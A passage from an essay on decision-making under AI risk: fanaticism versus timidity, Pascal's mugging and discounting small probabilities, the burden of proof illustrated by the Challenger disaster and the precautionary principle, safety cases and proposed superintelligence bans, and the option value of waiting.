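| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than one in a billion trillion |

After 50,000 trades the person will almost certainly die that night, though no single trade looks like the mistake. A reckless person takes every trade, and would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Other philosophers call this fanaticism. A timid person eventually stops, turning down a reward of any size to avoid a slightly higher chance of dying.

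The remaining option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. The usual objection is that a person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with.

Timidity is less sensible than it first appears. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine will switch on and save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it would save 999. Anyone would accept. The engineer then offers more improvements, each of which multiplies the number saved by ten but saves one fewer person if the fault occurs. After a thousand improvements, the machine saves an astronomical number of people, or nobody if the fault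 occurs. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A person who is timid about that drop thinks no number of extra lives could make up for it, and so must reject at least one of the improvements.

The most natural reason for being timid is that there is a limit to how good things can get, so extra lives eventually add almost nothing. But then the value of helping people depends on how close the universe already is to the limit. If enough wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, it would hardly matter whether we greatly improved the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people.

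### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for accepting the reckless option. Its main example is a donor with $2,000 to spend on either bednets or research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The bednets will certainly save one person from dying of malaria, while the research has a minuscule chance of eventually bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

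In one argument, Wilkinson supposes that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. The gamble might still be better than saving one person for certain. But then it would stop being better if we multiplied all the numbers of people by 1,000, which is odd if every life counts equally. Alternatively, the gamble might never be better than even a trivial certain good, such as curing a headache. Then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a huge benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

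A different argument relies on events that nobody can affect. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, gives a simple version, which we can illustrate with small numbers. You can save one person for certain or take a 40% chance of saving three. Meanwhile, on a distant planet that you cannot influence, luck will save nobody if your gamble would pay off. If it wouldn't, luck will save either one person or two, with an overall chance of 30% for each. Adding the planet's survivors to yours gives these chances:

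| Total number saved | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you play safe | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| If you gamble | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The gamble is plainly better overall. If the planet should make no difference to your choice, the gamble must also be better without it. Nobody would call it fanatical to act on a 40% chance, but the same reasoning works for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving slightly more than a trillion people, as long as enough different things could happen on the planet. To reject this reasoning, you have to claim that the planet matters to your choice or that better odds don't make an option better.

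In a similar example from Wilkinson, people who reject fanaticism may have to prefer a gamble while they are unsure how much good happened in the Indus Valley civilisation thousands of years ago. Yet they would know that learning the answer, whatever it was, would make them stop preferring the gamble.

Fanatics have equally strange problems. In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 happy lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end, so a fanatic values a ticket for the game above any finite prize. Kosonen explains how to exploit this. Give the fanatic a ticket for a slightly better game, with one extra life in every prize. Whatever the prize turns out to be, the fanatic would pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game.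 Foreseeing that this would leave them with the worse game and $100 less, the fanatic pays $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange, even though they could refuse it for free.

Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive, and that seems right. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies to Wilkinson that convictions against fanaticism are more than a first reaction, because they grow stronger on reflection. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), prefers to set decision theory aside when it leads to absurd results, since people managed without it for most of history. That is a sensible attitude to the devil's tickets, but it leaves open whether decision theory should also be set aside for decisions about AI.

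### Treating small probabilities as zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends a simpler way to avoid Pascal's mugging. Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

Monton's reason is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well for somebody who can repeat a bet until the wins make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to do that with a mugger. Suppose a person accepted one such deal every second for 60 years, each with a one in a billion trillion chance of winning. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* puts the chance of winning even once at about two in a trillion.

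Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people are deciding about their own lives, but less when they are deciding what is morally best. The fate of the world depends on many people's decisions, and if enough people take long shots, some will succeed. This is a fair reply for donors who back unrelated projects, but it is less convincing for extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once and everyone working to prevent it depends on the same outcome.

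Monton's proposal needs a threshold, and it is hard to see why it should be one in a million rather than one in a billion. Any threshold will lead people to make odd choices about chances below it. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives the example of choosing between two free missile launchers to use against an asteroid, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with half that chance. Someone who rounds both chances down to zero has no reason to pick the better launcher. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that such a person will not care whether the outcome they are ignoring is bad or much worse.

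Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold also raises the problem of how to group them. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. A player can lose at most one dollar and will probably win a fortune. But if there are enough possible prizes, each one is less probable than the threshold, and a person who ignored them all would see no reason to play. Beckstead and Thomas point out that even a 50% chance of ten happy years covers many slightly different ways those years could go, each very improbable.

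The same thing happens with actions. Rethink Priorities discusses Chappell's example, in which a billion people could each take an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping a killer asteroid. If everyone acts and the chances are independent, they have about a 63% chance of saving the world. But if each person ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts.

Defenders of discounting have tried to repair it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game, because the prizes in the middle now count, but it is still timid. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025) proposes grouping similar payoffs and judging repeated or collective actions together. Driving a single mile carries a risk of death of around one in 500 million, which might seem too small to justify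 a seatbelt. Over a lifetime the risk is about one in 100, so a policy of always wearing one makes sense. The essay concedes that it has no answer to a game with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times as large as the last. Pietro Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that one way of deciding which small probabilities to ignore leads back to the fanatical verdicts.

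Rethink Priorities gives a more convincing reason for rounding down, based on where a probability comes from. A roulette player at an honest casino knows that the chance of a 12 is 1 in 38. But the estimate that one mugger in a billion tells the truth is a guess, and our evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from one in a trillion. It may then be reasonable to treat all such figures as zero. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on the quality of the evidence. It would still allow action against the asteroid, because people know the chance of success in that case.

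This version is the most useful for AI, where nearly every probability is a guess. It gives us a reason to ignore somebody who claims a one in a billion trillion chance of saving the world, but not to ignore a risk that could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%.

### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

People who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging sometimes infer from the size of the stakes that the probability must be tiny. Yudkowsky, who coined the term, considers this a misuse. He argues that Pascal's wager fails because the probability is low, and that a danger does not become improbable by being enormous. He also refuses to justify work on existential risk by multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. If one project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, he thinks people should be able to find another with a better chance.

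Lewis thinks the objection would fail even if the risk were far smaller than most people in AI safety believe. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and these failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators, and people admire them for it. Astronomers search for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although the chance of such an impact is between about one in a million and one in ten million per century.

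Lewis also shows how dividing a risk into small pieces can hide it. Crossing a British road once without looking carries perhaps an eight-in-a-million risk of injury. Someone who did this every day for 60 years would have about a one-in-six chance of being hurt.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses seatbelts to explain a limit of examples like these. Wearing a seatbelt requires almost no sacrifice, so people's willingness to wear one is a poor guide to how much they should give up for a similar chance of a benefit. Simulator training requires more, but still far less than grounding every aeroplane. Lewis would probably accept this, since the examples are meant to show only that one-in-a-million chances belong in the ordinary weighing of benefits and drawbacks, which may still favour not acting.

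A high probability of catastrophe does not by itself answer the Pascal objection. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point in 2026, in the post that compared work on AI safety with voting. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do this is absurdly small, but he reminds you that the number of people affected is even more absurdly large. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. His reply fails because the chance that giving him your wallet would change the outcome is still tiny.

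The stranger is right about the 50%, but that doesn't justify handing over your wallet, because the decision depends on how likely handing it over is to make a difference. Similarly, a p(doom) of 20% doesn't show that anyone's work on AI safety is worthwhile. Thornley still thinks that an individual's chance of preventing a catastrophe is high enough to justify the work, partly because most readers are within about four acquaintances of presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is a weak reason, since influence fades quickly along a chain of acquaintances. People who try to help can also make matters worse, and Thornley agrees that they should count the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of preventing one.

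p(doom) is more informative when the question is what a government should do. A government can pass laws and pay thousands of researchers, so if the risk is large, it can probably reduce it at least somewhat. Each dollar will still buy only a sliver of probability. Yudkowsky thinks this is unavoidable in any large project that either succeeds or fails, and would call the project Pascalian only if its whole chance of success were tiny.

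### One donor and one government

Suppose somebody has $4,000 to give away. Spent on bednets, it would save about one life, according to the figure in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. The essay also takes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill an estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about one in 100,000. That is another guess, but it will do for an illustration in which the catastrophe is extinction. If every dollar does equally well, the donor's chance of making the difference is

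(4,000 / 1,000,000,000) × (1 / 100,000), or one in 25 billion.

About eight billion people are alive, so the donation saves 8/25, or 0.32 lives in expectation. Bednets are about three times as good.

Now suppose a government spends $10 billion and, at the same rate, lowers the risk by one in 10,000. It saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. The donor faced the same cost per life but had a better use for the money. American regulators, however, have commonly valued preventing one death at around $10 million. Even if the American government counted only the country's 340 million people, the programme would save 34,000 lives in expectation, at about $294,000 each, and would easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

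The size of the risk limits these results, because nobody can lower a probability below zero. A government could believe that its programme would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points if it shared the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, but not if it put the risk at 1 in 30 million.

People who work on the problem full time may have much better odds of making a difference than the donor. If 10,000 of them together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would on average lower it by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives in expectation.

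### Adding people who do not exist yet

The donor might choose differently if future people count too. At odds of one in 25 billion, AI safety does better than bednets if more than 25 billion lives are at stake. Eight billion people are alive today, and another 17 billion will be born in about 130 years at roughly the current rate of 130 million births a year. So someone who cares about the next few generations as much as living people could prefer AI safety without assuming a vast future in space.

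This comparison assumes that saving a child from malaria does not change the size of later generations. If we also counted the child's descendants, bednets would look better. People who think it is no loss if someone never exists have no reason to change the original verdict.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future beings is far larger, at a trillion trillion. On that estimate, the $4,000 donation saves 40 trillion lives in expectation. It would match bednets even if its chance of preventing extinction were only one in a trillion trillion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* imagines an independent researcher called Goofus, whose work has a one in a hundred million trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. In expected value, funding Goofus beats buying bednets by 10,000 to one. The essay's author would treat the chance as zero and buy the bednets, as most people surely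 would.

The number of future people is very uncertain. For a trillion trillion to exist, humanity would have to survive for a very long time and probably spread beyond the Earth. If the chance of that were one in a million, the expected number would still be a billion billion, enough to outweigh everyone now alive. A high risk of extinction that lasted for centuries would make such a future much less likely, so people who are pessimistic about humanity's survival have less reason to rely on it.

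### Which arguments are open to the objection?

| Argument | Chance of making a difference | Does the Pascal objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A government should fund a $10 billion programme | One in 10,000 | No |
| A researcher should join 10,000 others | One in a million | No, by Lewis's standard |
| A donor should give $4,000 | One in 25 billion alone, or one in 100,000 as part of $1 billion | Only if we judge each gift separately |
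| A donor should fund Goofus because the future could be vast | One in a hundred million trillion | Yes |
| A state should ban a technology because nobody can rule out extinction | Not stated | Yes |

The donor's case shows why how we group actions matters outside philosophy. Judging the gift together with everyone else's stops us from dismissing it as a case of Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't make the gift better value. The gift still saves 0.32 living people in expectation, and the donor has to compare that with saving one.

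The argument for a ban is open to the objection only when it rests on the mere possibility of extinction. Someone who argues that extinction is likely, and that the ban would probably prevent it, is relying on large probabilities. Chappell's basic argument also avoids the objection if the risk is around 0.1% and precautions could remove a substantial part of it. Flint's argument is more vulnerable to it because it includes no estimate of how much any action would help.

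People who want to build superintelligence quickly can make the same mistake. An entrepreneur who asks for billions of dollars because of a tiny chance of creating an unimaginably good future is much closer to Pascal's mugger than an official who asks for money to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

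## Who has to prove what?

The risk from AI may be too large to compare with Pascal's mugging, but nobody has proved either that the danger is real or that advanced AI will be safe. When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has it, so the defendant goes free unless guilt is proved. In arguments about AI, each side tends to assume that the other has the burden.

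### Courts and emergency rooms

How much evidence people should demand depends partly on what happens if they are wrong. The philosopher Douglas compares emergency rooms with courts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Doctors treat suspected heart attacks on limited evidence, even though many of the patients turn out not to have had one, because sending a real case home could be fatal. Courts require stronger evidence, and so acquit some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

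Douglas thinks scientists face the same choice. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats the chemical dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Classing the doubtful slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and may weaken the rules on it, while classing them as cancerous may cause needless regulation. Douglas argues that scientists can't avoid this choice by reporting their uncertainty and leaving the rest to officials, because they would still have to decide whether their estimate of the uncertainty was good enough.

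The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that such high stakes require. He argues that people who want to set the concern aside bear a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, and that anyone who calls this unfair has misunderstood risk management.

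Price also suggests a very rough upper limit for acceptable risk. About one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident, and he argues that AI that threatens the whole species should be at least that safe. The comparison is shaky because it is unclear what would count as one "flight" for AI. Aviation also took many decades of crashes and repairs to reach that figure, and nobody could have shown it was that safe before the first passengers boarded. Price would presumably answer that humanity could not learn from an AI accident that wiped it out.

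Price makes the modest recommendation that people study the short-term and long-term risks of AI together. His principle supports this, but it does not show that weak evidence justifies every response. A doctor will order an ECG on a slight suspicion, but wants far better evidence before operating.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rings would seal too slowly. On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), a lot of soot had got past one of the seals. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

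*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that NASA managers objected when Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in the cold. One manager said he was appalled. When somebody asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data. Somebody also pointed out that soot had got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so perhaps temperature was not the cause. This was a reasonable objection, though Boisjoly replied that the leak on a cold launch had been much worse. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members.

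Before earlier launches, Thiokol had always had to show that its rockets were ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, one of Boisjoly's colleagues said, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, opposed the launch at first but gave way after a superior told him to put on his management hat. He testified that he did not realise until days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

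Nobody could have met the new standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals held even on the day of the disaster, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could only have shown that the chance of failure was too high.

Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. On management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman doubted that even great care could get the rate down to 1 in 1,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

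Managers had also taken past success as evidence of safety. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three, because in a test a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

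Price admits that the Challenger case differs from AI. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, nobody was about to launch an AI system of the kind he feared, and NASA at least had a procedure for deciding. Challenger is also famous because the warning was right, whereas hardly anyone remembers a launch that engineers delayed for no good reason. So the case is good evidence that a demand for proof of danger can be impossible to meet, but it doesn't show how often people should heed warnings.

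### A threshold for a particular measure

"Big bang, low bar" leaves out how expensive a precaution is and whether it would work. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p. A measure costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. The measure is worth taking when the second figure is smaller:

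C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which is the same as p > C / (eL).

If the measure removes the whole risk, e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. The earlier formula for false and missed alarms gives the same threshold, because a false alarm wastes C and a missed alarm loses L − C more than acting would have.

Suppose that losing Challenger and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as waiting for a warmer day, and that waiting would have halved the risk. Waiting would then have been justified if the risk of losing the shuttle was above 1 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was above that threshold, and management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was below it. Both estimates were for an ordinary flight, and this one was colder than any before it.

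If the American government counted only its own 340 million people and valued preventing each death at $10 million, extinction caused by AI would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The costs and effects below are made up for illustration.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of the risk removed (e) | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting duties | $1 billion | 1% | 0.003%, or 1 in 34,000 |
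| A ten-year halt that every country observes | $10 trillion | 50% | 0.6% |
| The same halt, which rivals mostly evade | $10 trillion | 5% | 6% |

The testing duties are worth having even on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. The well-observed halt is worth having on the AI experts' estimate of 3%, but not on the superforecasters'. If rivals evade the halt, it isn't worth having even at 3%. If the halt also delayed treatments that would have saved a million Americans, C would double to $20 trillion, which would double the thresholds for the halt.

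The formula shows why people who agree about p can still disagree about policy, and why no probability is high enough to justify a measure that makes matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, which would make e negative. One of their readers replied that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that prediction either. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to advocates who assume that a halt would help.

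### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, a rule for regulating uncertain dangers, grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, long before anyone applied such a rule to AI. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

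This weak form of the principle rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but officials still have to decide which measures are worth the expense. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that the weak form is even compatible with the "innovation principle" that opponents of the precautionary principle prefer, because both require officials to account for the losses that errors would cause.

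Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) says that an activity should not go ahead when people do not fully understand its potential harms. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and human rights law together already oblige states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They say the precautionary principle has spread from the environment to public health and food safety and has become a general principle of international law. In their view, scientific disagreement is no excuse for inaction when leading experts think AI may do irreversible harm. They compare the position with that of small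 island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, whose representative said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They add that human rights law requires states to protect life.

Past cases give the argument some support. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania for failing to assess an industrial danger properly and to inform the public. In a dispute about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted AI products might use that ruling to defend itself against a trade complaint.

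Lawyers do not agree that the precautionary principle binds states in general, let alone outside environmental law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal lacks sufficient support, but think it logical for AI, because developers should understand their own products. They would keep AI products off the market until their potential harms are "fully understood", a test that hardly any complex product would pass. Their case that states must act on the danger is more convincing than their case for this rule.

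### When every choice is risky

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids every option. For example, nobody can prove that it is safe either to block or to allow an AI system that designs medicines. If a government blocks the system, some patients may die for lack of a drug, and if it allows the system, somebody may use it to design a poison.

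Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and ignore others. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. Air crashes, for example, frighten people more than heat waves. In the same way, killer robots from a film come to mind more easily than a cure nobody has discovered yet.

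This is a strong objection to precaution as a universal rule. But the risks on each side are not always equally bad, and officials can weigh a delay in new medicines against human extinction. Sunstein agrees, and has proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, regulators may act on weaker evidence and allow a large margin of safety, but should choose the least expensive measures that work.

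He returns to the problem in *‘We simply do not know’*, where he considers the maximin rule: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second seems better. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, thinks the rule makes sense when three things are true:

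- there are no reliable probabilities;
- people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk;
- the worst outcome is unacceptable.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes dangers that somebody has merely made up.

AI arguably meets the first and last of the three conditions, but the second is a problem. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The size of the loss depends on what is banned, and a ban on all AI would plainly fail the second condition. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's systems in use, so people would lose only what those systems could not provide, though that might include cures for major diseases. Sunstein also warns that others have used the rule against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out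 of date.

### The case for putting the burden on the alarmed

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Human extinction within decades is an extraordinary claim, and people who make it should expect others to ask for strong evidence before believing it.

But believing a claim and acting on it require different amounts of evidence. Suppose you first give the danger a probability of 1 in 10,000, then see evidence that multiplies the odds by 100. Your probability should rise to about 1%, so you should still think the danger is very probably not real. But 1% is far above the threshold for the testing duties in the table, and a little above the threshold for the halt that every country observes. The saying is therefore a good reason not to announce that AI will kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to refuse to test AI systems.

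Narayanan and Kapoor object on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that forbids companies to release AI models for anyone to download and modify owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited, and a probability that nobody can check is not an adequate explanation. They therefore put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, and prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

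The principle is most attractive when the belief in question is religious or moral, but the dispute over AI is mostly about forecasts and what causes what. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found this pattern in *Why They Disagree*, where they used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

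Governments often act on disputed forecasts, such as when they set interest rates or build flood defences. If one reasonable dissenter were enough to stop them, they could do almost nothing about a new danger. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, and a company that acts on this belief exposes everyone else to the risk that it is wrong. States already forbid some risky conduct before it harms anyone, as they do with drunk driving.

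The comparison with drunk driving only goes so far, because that danger is well documented and a driver who loses a licence can look up the reason. A developer who loses a business because of a guess about AI's risks has a real grievance. A government can still restrict AI, but it must give reasons that people can examine, and better reasons for severe restrictions.

### Making developers prove safety

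One way to put the burden of proof on developers is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already have to produce safety cases. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks the skills to help anyone make a biological weapon, and submit test results to support this. If the model has those skills, the developer would have to show that its safeguards would stop people from using the model for that purpose.

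Developers know their systems best and can afford the work. Critics no longer have to describe a catastrophe in detail, which Nielsen pointed out can itself be dangerous.

Developers may also write whatever gets their product approved. NASA required its contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly, but the Presidential Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paperwork for Challenger's last flight.

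Standards can slip too. Feynman described a rule that, roughly, let an engine part fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA let them run for as long as the first blades found to be cracked had run. It then argued that a crack counted as a failure only if the blade broke. A safety case is therefore worth much more if outsiders check it and somebody other than the developer sets the standard beforehand.

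A milder rule would require developers to look for dangers but not to prove that there are none. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. A technology industry group complained that this would force developers to write "speculative fiction". That complaint would be stronger against a rule that made developers rule out every imagined disaster than against one that made them check for plausible ones.

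The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how such a ban could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval to use more than 10²², and inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips. People could keep using existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the limit is below what companies had already used by 2025.

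Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the halt might last decades. They concede that it would mean giving up useful technology and would create some risk of authoritarian rule, and that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. They make an exception for AI because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, given that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

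A safety case is about a particular system that inspectors can examine. The Statement requires agreement about a kind of system that nobody has built, so no company could satisfy it by passing a test. Scientists would need a theory good enough to predict how a superintelligence would behave, and even then a stubborn minority could prevent a consensus for decades. People who expect the first serious mistake to be irreversible will think this is the right standard, but it looks like a permanent ban to anyone who puts the risk at 0.1%.

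The demand for public support gives a say to the people who would bear the risk, most of whom have never agreed to it. It has nothing to do with proof, so it would also let a frightened public block a technology that was safe.

### Matching the burden to the response

When the question is whether AI risk deserves attention, Price is right that the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger. They should have good evidence that the risk is negligible, because a false alarm wastes little. Someone asking for research money has to prove only a little more than someone asking for attention.

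The burden of proof falls most clearly on developers when the issue is disclosure. They have the test results, and outsiders cannot be expected to prove a danger from evidence they are not allowed to see. A judge of the International Court of Justice gave much the same reason for reversing the burden in a 1995 dispute over French nuclear tests. A government still has to explain why it wants the information, but a plausible danger is reason enough.

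For restrictions, it makes sense to divide the burden of proof. The government should first justify the rule. A developer who wants to release a powerful system should then have to show that it meets the standard, as Thiokol did for its space shuttle boosters before every launch until the Challenger disaster.

Advocates of prohibition have the most to prove, including that rivals would obey the ban. If they succeed, the burden of proof passes to whoever wants to lift it. The law should specify what evidence would be enough and who would judge it. Otherwise, a ban that supporters defended as temporary could last indefinitely without anyone having to justify it again.

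## When is it better to wait?

People who agree on who bears the burden of proof still have to decide when to act. They may all say "Let's wait until we know more" and yet support opposite policies. Some mean that developers should not build or release a more powerful system until researchers understand it better, while others mean that governments should delay making rules as companies keep building. The better policy depends mainly on which step would be harder to undo and whether anyone would learn anything from the delay.

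### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the basic argument for waiting while thinking about wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but once it has flooded the valley, it can't get the old one back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that because of this difference, a government that may learn more later can be right to delay the dam even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This holds even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. The OECD uses the more exact term "quasi-option value" for what people gain from the information that a delay brings.

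A small example shows how this works. Suppose a technology could be in use for two periods. If it is benign, it yields 10 in each period of use. If it is harmful, releasing it causes a permanent loss of 100, whenever the release happens. Waiting for one period reveals which it is. With a 10% chance of harm, the expected values are:

- release now: 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8
- wait, then release only if benign: 0.9 × 10 = 9

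Releasing now is better than never releasing, which is worth 0, but waiting is better still because it gives up 9 in expected benefits and avoids an expected loss of 10. Releasing now and waiting are equally good when the chance of harm is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who compared releasing now only with never releasing would go ahead at any chance below 1 in 6, or about 17%. If the chance is between 9% and 17%, that person would release now, which has a positive expected value, even though waiting has a higher one.

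Real delays seldom reveal everything. Let p be the chance of harm, L the size of the loss, b the benefit of one period's use, and q the chance that a delay of one period exposes the harm if there is any. If people will release the technology unless they discover that it is harmful, they should wait when

p × q × L > (1 − p) × b.

The left side is the expected loss the delay prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit it gives up. In the example, a delay that always exposed the harm would prevent a loss of 10 and give up a benefit of 9. If it exposed the harm only 80% of the time, it would prevent a loss of 8, and releasing now would be better.

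If people learn nothing during the delay, q is zero and waiting has no option value. Releasing in the second period would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so people who had waited would never release the technology and would end up with 0 instead of 8. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what people will find out during it, or what they will do to make the technology safer.

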